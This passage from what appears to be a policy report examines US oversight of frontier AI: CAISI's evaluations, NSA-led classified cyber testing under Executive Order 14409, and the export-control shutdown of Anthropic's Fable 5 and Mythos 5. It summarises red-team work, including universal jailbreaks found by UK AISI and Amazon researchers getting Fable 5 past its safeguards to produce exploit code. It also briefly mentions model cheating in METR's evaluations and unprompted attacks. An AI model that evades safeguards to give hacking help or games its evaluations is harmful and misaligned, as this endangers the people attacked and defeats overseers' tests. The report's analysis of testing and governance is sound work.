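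The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, while others led it to correct how it enforced its rules or to retrain its classifiers. One group of configuration errors allowed harmful material to enter or leave the system without triggering moderation.

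By the end, UK AISI judged the full system substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while developing them. An ordinary user who set off so many warnings would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI doesn't claim to have fixed every weakness in the dozen reports. Still, its technical account is specific, and it had little reason to invent an attack on its own product.

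### More than 40 evaluations, few public reports

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST includes assessments after release in this total, so the number of models CAISI tested before launch is smaller. Readers also cannot tell from the total how long each evaluation took, how many concerned the same model, or how often a developer changed something as a result.

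The centre then stopped publishing reports. In August members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. In late November the news section of the centre's page still featured an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and test it without Z.ai's permission, and CAISI had no Z.ai secrets to protect. CAISI's mission also includes assessing the abilities and security flaws of foreign rivals' models. Publishing a report on an American model is riskier, because it may expose a partner's confidential information and discourage that company from sharing its next model.

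The centre's silence may have a reasonable explanation. More of its work may be classified, or it may lack the time to write reports after losing staff. Or officials may have decided to withhold findings that would embarrass American companies. The public evidence doesn't show which is true, but UK AISI kept publishing through the summer despite facing the same pressures over secrecy and consent.

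### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

If one technical specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's annual $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. The TRAINS Taskforce brings in more experts, whose salaries other agencies pay. But those experts have other work, and testing frontier models requires staff who can start when a developer offers a model and work on it full-time for a few weeks.

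Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told lawmakers in January 2026 that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, which suggests the tests are useful to the company but doesn't show that they are demanding.

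Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job.

Giving up the equity dealt with the obvious financial conflict of interest. If the Post is right, officials objected to the association itself. That standard would rule out many of the people best able to do the job, because much of the expertise in testing frontier models is at the companies that make them. UK AISI has recruited heavily from those companies.

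Chris Fall replaced Burns but resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the centre still had no permanent head in November. Because Raman also runs the rest of NIST, he has less time than a full-time head would to bargain with developers over access or resist pressure from elsewhere in the government.

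### Closer to the White House

On 12 October CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

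In November two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House arrangement had begun informally, with CAISI officials recently asked to report to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. An informal arrangement makes it harder to tell whether this has happened, because it may leave no record of who saw a draft or asked for a change. A scientist who reports to the president's advisers may also tone down a conclusion without being asked.

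CAISI has never had much formal independence. It has always answered to the commerce secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, and no founding statute fixes its duties or protects its director. Public funding means it doesn't rely on fees from the companies it tests, but doesn't protect it from pressure from a president who wants those companies to succeed. Its mission, as NIST describes it, also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so CAISI both tests American models and defends their makers' interests abroad.

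Supporters of the move think that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, and it would matter because a finding about a dangerous model is of little use if nobody with power reads it. The case for more money is weaker so far. By November, about seven months after Lutnick's reported invitation, CAISI's budget was still $10 million, though Congress sets budgets yearly, so an increase could take longer.

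Trump has also created another federal body concerned with AI, the Super Intelligence Force. In October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, with the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the force and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks. In its statement, the White House did not describe any testing role for the force or any power to stop a model's release.

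Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks these appointments turn model safety into a national security matter that the executive handles in secret and at its own discretion, while consumer protection, privacy and civil rights receive less attention. Secrecy is justified for some of the work, such as questions about weapons design, but it is harder to justify withholding whether a test took place, what kind of access CAISI received, or whether the developer fixed what CAISI found. CAISI could publish these facts for each model after its release, which would give outsiders some way to notice if the White House began to interfere.

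## Executive Order 14409: classified testing led by the National Security Agency

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its skill at hacking. The order puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of classified tests of how well new models can hack. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows how states break into computers. The US Commerce Department's testing centre keeps its own agreements with developers for unclassified tests.

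### What section 3 sets up

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified testing process and design a voluntary framework for developers.

The tests measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials, but doesn't need their agreement. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to see its own result.

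The framework lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner.

Trusted partners get the model early so that they can defend themselves. A power company, for example, could use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals can use the model too. Elsewhere, the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models.

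The 30-day access comes with protections for the developer's secrets, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider theft, intellectual property, non-disclosure and how officials may use the model. The order leaves the details to the framework and applies these protections only to the 30-day access, not to the earlier test that decides whether a model is covered. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

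The order omits much of what a tester needs. It does not cover versions with reduced safeguards, whose computers the model runs on, or what officials should do if the results are bad. A developer could take part by offering only the release version with all its safeguards on.

### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House added this clause after an earlier draft, according to Just Security, a journal of national security law. It also cut the review window from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

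The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This did not legally contradict the order, because the export power does not come from section 3, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it a "stark contradiction". But a company deciding whether to volunteer may not care which law officials would use against it.

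OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, gave critics more evidence. The company had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that the change was "at the request of the US government". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the system is "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, and it may have shared the government's concerns. But for 12 days its public release depended on officials' approval, which is close to preclearance in practice.

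### One model's calendar

The table shows how a hypothetical model might move through the process in 2027. Only the 30-day limit comes from the order. The other dates are illustrative, because the order doesn't set a length for the classified test or for the period when only trusted partners have the model.

| Date | Step | Where the developer can decline |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer tells the government about a model still in development | It can choose not to make contact |
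| 18 January to 1 February | The NSA runs the classified test | It can withhold the model |
| 1 February | The NSA's director decides that the model is covered | It can't refuse the label, but the label alone imposes no duty |
| 3 February to 5 March | The government has access for 30 days | It can refuse access or offer fewer days |
| By 5 March | The developer and the government agree on trusted partners | It can choose partners by itself |
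| 5 March | Trusted partners receive the model | It can skip this stage and release to everyone |
| 2 April | General release | It needs no approval under the order |

The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, not before public release. In this example, the public gets the model 58 days after the government's access begins and 81 days after first contact. If the director had decided on 1 February that the model was not covered, the process would have ended then.

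Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly what the EU's Code of Practice recommends. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that nobody has defined what starts the 30-day period, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it ends. She wants release to follow automatically unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons.

The order does not require a second test if the model changes before release, so a model that fell below the threshold in January could exceed it by April. According to Just Security, drug regulators have an easier task because a drug has a known formula.

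### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

The order calls for a framework designed "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details on the morning of 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Later that day, officials briefed a few companies and told them the text would stay private (Semafor, *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

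Press reports describe some of the framework's content. Companies can submit closed models, whose weights they do not release, for government review under agreed security terms, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework also explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations that were already under way, so it may mostly have formalized existing practice.

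In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted to go further and get access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished and that companies did not have to disclose their participation or results. Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, so the government has apparently used the process at least once since August.

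The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to UK AISI, which had lost access to Mythos 5.1 six weeks earlier, though no public evidence ties that decision to the framework. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. Its officials met the large developers again on 3 December, but to discuss a separate accord on company audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

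### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch its mistakes. For example, if the NSA's staff failed to draw out a model's full capabilities, they might wrongly conclude that it fell below the threshold, and the developer and the public might never learn why.

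Other regulators also set and apply standards, and few organisations know as much about attacks by states as the NSA. But companies can usually read an ordinary regulator's standard and appeal against its decisions, and the order provides for neither. The officials whom the director must consult are a partial check, but they all work for the same president.

The NSA is also a likely user of the models it tests. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because the NSA hacks foreign networks, it might value a model's hacking ability, which it is supposed to treat as a warning. The order calls for limits on how officials use a model during the review, but the public can't see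 whether the framework contains strong limits.

Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, non-government organisations that do long-term technical work for a sponsoring agency. She names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The Defense Department would appoint centres as assessors, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work this way in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services.

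The centres would have little reason to favour a developer, since their agreements restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers for money. They are less independent of the NSA, because it belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint them and already has contracts with them. They could probably catch a badly designed test, but they might be slower to object if the department wanted a particular result.

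The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but gives no estimate of either. It considers the burden manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. These would shorten the set-up but not the assessment. If a centre used 10 of the 21 working days, the NSA would have 11 left to check its work. Testing before the window opened would avoid this but might delay the release. It would be simplest for both teams to test at the same time, if the developer could support both.

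### Who counts as a trusted partner

A security company that gets access to a covered model a month before its competitors can find flaws that they can't, and a bank without early access has less time to prepare. About 100 organisations had early access by early August, according to De Mooy, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

According to the Center for American Progress, the administration could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. The developer also has some influence over the list because it chooses partners jointly with the government, though it might not use that influence if it needs the government's goodwill.

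Officials have some reason to keep partners' names secret, because a list would show foreign hackers who has the model. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on an organisation's function, after consulting the NSA and CISA. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant would have some basis for a complaint. Publishing the criteria is cheaper and easier than bringing in new assessors, and it would not reveal anything about the tests.

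### Dangers and developers outside the process

The order covers models based only on their hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking. The administration could reply that the order addressed the danger Mythos Preview had just made urgent, and that CAISI already tests for biological and chemical risks. That division of labour is fair in principle, but CAISI has few resources for its part. A test of ability also does not cover unprompted attacks like those of July 2026.

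Developers can also decline to take part, and the order contains no penalty for refusing. Lawyers at the firm Skadden nevertheless expect that non-participants could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

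These pressures work best on large American companies, which sell to the government and have seen what happened to Anthropic. They have little effect on Chinese developers, whose open models anyone can download. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, adds that foreign companies may face objections at home if they submit a model to an American spy agency. Critics who call the system compulsory and those who call it too weak can therefore both be right, because the pressures affect developers differently.

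Secrecy widens the gap. According to Semafor, companies that officials have not briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Developers of open models were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), even though they have the most to gain from an early test because they can't recall a model after its release.

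### What classification gains and what it withholds

Because the testing is classified, NSA staff can test a model on software flaws that are still secret, or compare it with the methods of foreign intelligence services, without revealing either. Keeping the threshold and results secret also helps, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, and a criminal who read the results would learn which model to steal and which defences it can get past.

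Outsiders can't check the work when testing is classified. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating, and readers know how much only because METR published the calculations. A classified test could depend on an equally important choice, and even most of the developer's engineers might not hear of it, because they lack security clearances. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria.

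Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that testing is meant to give people a reason to trust a model, which a secret process can't do. This is too strong, since a secret test can still lead a developer to fix a weakness, but it can't reassure anyone who doubts the company or the government. The secrecy may also have spread to other tests. De Mooy mentions a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

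In export controls, the government has for decades published simple thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes following this precedent for AI. Developers would know when to expect a review because the threshold for computing power or ability would be public, but the tests would stay classified. Developers may try to stay just under any public threshold, and a model can improve through further training without using much more computing power. De Mooy therefore treats the threshold only as a trigger for closer testing.

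She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, as well as prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. None of this would help an attacker much, and the figures would let Congress see whether reviews regularly overran 30 days or whether one company's models took longer than another's.

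## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners anywhere from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, before any court had decided whether it had the power to impose them.

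### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5's classifiers block risky requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's launch post, which The Indian Express quotes.

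In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), another source said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. Both sources were close to Anthropic. No law required approval, so any approval was probably informal.

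Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, according to Fortune (2026). Officials later referred only to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon (Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). At least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of 11 June and the next morning.

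On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

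The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most US controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. It usually controls exports through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

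Lutnick's letter was far broader. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*).

Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign person controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa has exported them to India.

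Americans could legally have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, and the order allowed no time to build one. An email address, a payment card or a US location doesn't establish citizenship. Many requests also came through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company's internal tool can send a foreign employee's request to the model automatically, so Anthropic would have had to rely on its business customers to check their own users.

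The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The shutdown was therefore worldwide partly because Anthropic did not already verify its customers' citizenship. A developer that did could have kept selling its model to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse it. Export control is an unreliable way to halt a dangerous release, because it becomes weaker as companies get better at checking who their customers are.

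### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

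Section 744.22 is an awkward basis for a worldwide ban because it concerns particular countries. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But it knows of no precedent for using that concern to restrict all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. The model stays on the company's servers, and users send prompts and receive answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might be controlling.

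The first is the model's weights. Export law fits them best because they are clearly technology, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on the weights would therefore apply to few people other than the foreign employees who work with them.

The government could instead control the models' answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build controlled hacking software might count as technology. This would justify restricting some answers, but Lutnick restricted both models as a whole and did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help to build.

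Finally, the government could treat access itself as the export. This is the only reading that fits the breadth of the order, but it has the weakest legal support. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

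The government's best argument is that users can distill a model by training another one on its answers to huge numbers of questions. With enough access, this can transfer much of the technology, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also requires heavy use, so it would better justify limits on suspicious accounts than a ban that covers even a single prompt from a Canadian lawyer.

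Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the case for the order, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for controlling the model, but it doesn't establish that someone who uses the model has received it.

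Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. The critics have the better argument on remote access, but without a ruling the department can still claim the power.

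### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to lead White House AI policy, gave the fullest public explanation of the administration's case. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account and Anthropic's response. The table also draws on Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's statements, and what officials and a company source told Axios.

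| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The seriousness of the flaw | It gave users a way to the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | It was narrow and revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known |
| Other companies' models | None exceeded the bar that Mythos had set | Several could find the same vulnerabilities |
| The talks on 12 June | Officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and Amodei refused | Officials gave 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat |
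| The danger abroad | Military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models | The company already blocked access from China |

Anthropic later published evidence for its view. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If so, a Chinese intelligence officer could have done everything in Amazon's report without access to Fable 5.

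Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

But these were Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic had shown Moussouris the report. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to do. Someone might have extended their method, and Anthropic says the underlying model, without safeguards, can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials therefore had good reason to investigate even a small breach. But they published no evidence that this one led to anything larger, and without such evidence the case for an immediate worldwide ban is weak.

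Another possible motive is harder to assess. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the flaw. If the suspicion was well founded, the order would have had a stronger basis than the flaw alone, but Anthropic would have been working on the wrong problem.

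Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had any connection with the order. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. His remarks make it harder to trust a decision for which the government gave no technical reasons, though they don't show that the dispute caused the order.

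### How the finding reached Anthropic

Anthropic received the finding about Fable 5 in a much more confused way than OpenAI had received CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent. Amazon contacted Anthropic directly. The government raised the matter by telephone, and on the evening of 12 June Anthropic still had only "verbal evidence" from officials. It had read a report it believed was the basis for the order, but the letter did not identify the flaw or explain what would count as a fix.

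The detailed technical work began after the shutdown. Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined them for a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

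CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own report would be better evidence, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's specialists thought well even of the safeguards that had prompted the order.

### The terms of release

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick could change it "at any time" (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Axios, 2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed under export control.

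He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

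Anthropic's announcement was more specific. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic said it will give designated government partners early access to the models and their safeguards, and its technical staff will work alongside the testers. It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard.

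Some of what Anthropic promised continued work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years. But the company made these promises while the government controlled whether it could sell its newest models, and government testers gained more access as a result. The power to block a release can therefore give the government access to models even when no law requires developers to provide it. The arrangement is fragile, since neither the public nor other developers know its exact terms. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the June letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

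### The request to OpenAI

At the government's request, OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks.

OpenAI complied but objected to the process. It said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", Gold reports. Altman wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

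The request kept GPT-5.6 Sol from general release for 13 days, apparently without a legal order, compared with the 18 days that the formal order had kept Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI had just seen officials shut down a competitor's models after what the officials described as a refusal. Two weeks earlier, a person familiar with the Anthropic case had told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House".

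The request did less damage than the order because it came before the public launch. Nobody had built a business on GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Fable 5's customers lost a product they were already using, with at most a few hours' warning. This is a practical reason to settle such disputes during pre-deployment testing, but not a reason to settle them through private requests.

### Stopping a release without a procedure

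The government can impose export controls quickly. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the shutdown, whereas public consultation on a new rule would have taken months. If Amazon had found a reliable way to attack power stations, few people would have wanted the government to wait.

The order did not follow from the government's pre-release tests. If the testers had missed a serious flaw, officials had reason to ask why. If they had seen similar flaws and judged them tolerable, the 12 June order overrode that judgement. The public evidence doesn't show which happened. A government that both tests models and has the power to stop their deployment needs a rule for when a new report conflicts with its testers' earlier judgement.

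Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the decision in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office. They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, who had carried them out, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

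Other developers needed the same answers. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, but did not define that level. A jailbreak alone can't be the test, because testers have found narrow jailbreaks in every major model. Anthropic argued that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, that rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs to use them, and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 flaw would score very low on the first criterion. The scale is sensible, but Anthropic proposed it just after losing two products because of a jailbreak report, so someone other than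 the developers should set the score at which a model has to come off the market.

Written findings would have helped even if the government had kept the technical details from the public. Anthropic could have tested the claim or fixed the flaw without guessing what officials meant. A reviewer with the right clearance could have checked whether the evidence justified a worldwide ban or only a new filter.

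Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the restriction. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still argue, as Legion did, that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but such cases are difficult and slow. A delay of two or three weeks will usually end before a judge decides anything.

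Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI systems. A foreign hospital or bank that depends on an American model can lose access to it because of a letter that its own government has never seen. Repeated shutdowns could also push foreign customers towards open-weight models, which no government can recall once people have downloaded them.

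In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed a similar process in an essay earlier that month, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism. Although supporting such a law in general is easier than accepting its decision about one's own product, Anthropic's position was at least consistent.

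Mayer Brown suggests a smaller reform, in which the bureau would identify the technical features that worry it and publish them in an existing category for newly controlled technologies. Developers would then know in advance when they needed a licence. This would not settle whether remote access is an export, and it would provide no appeal. Congress could address both by creating an emergency power for AI models. An order under that power would expire after a short fixed period unless the government gave written reasons and an independent reviewer upheld them. With such a power, the government could still have acted the day after Jassy's call, but it would have had to defend its evidence while the models were still offline.

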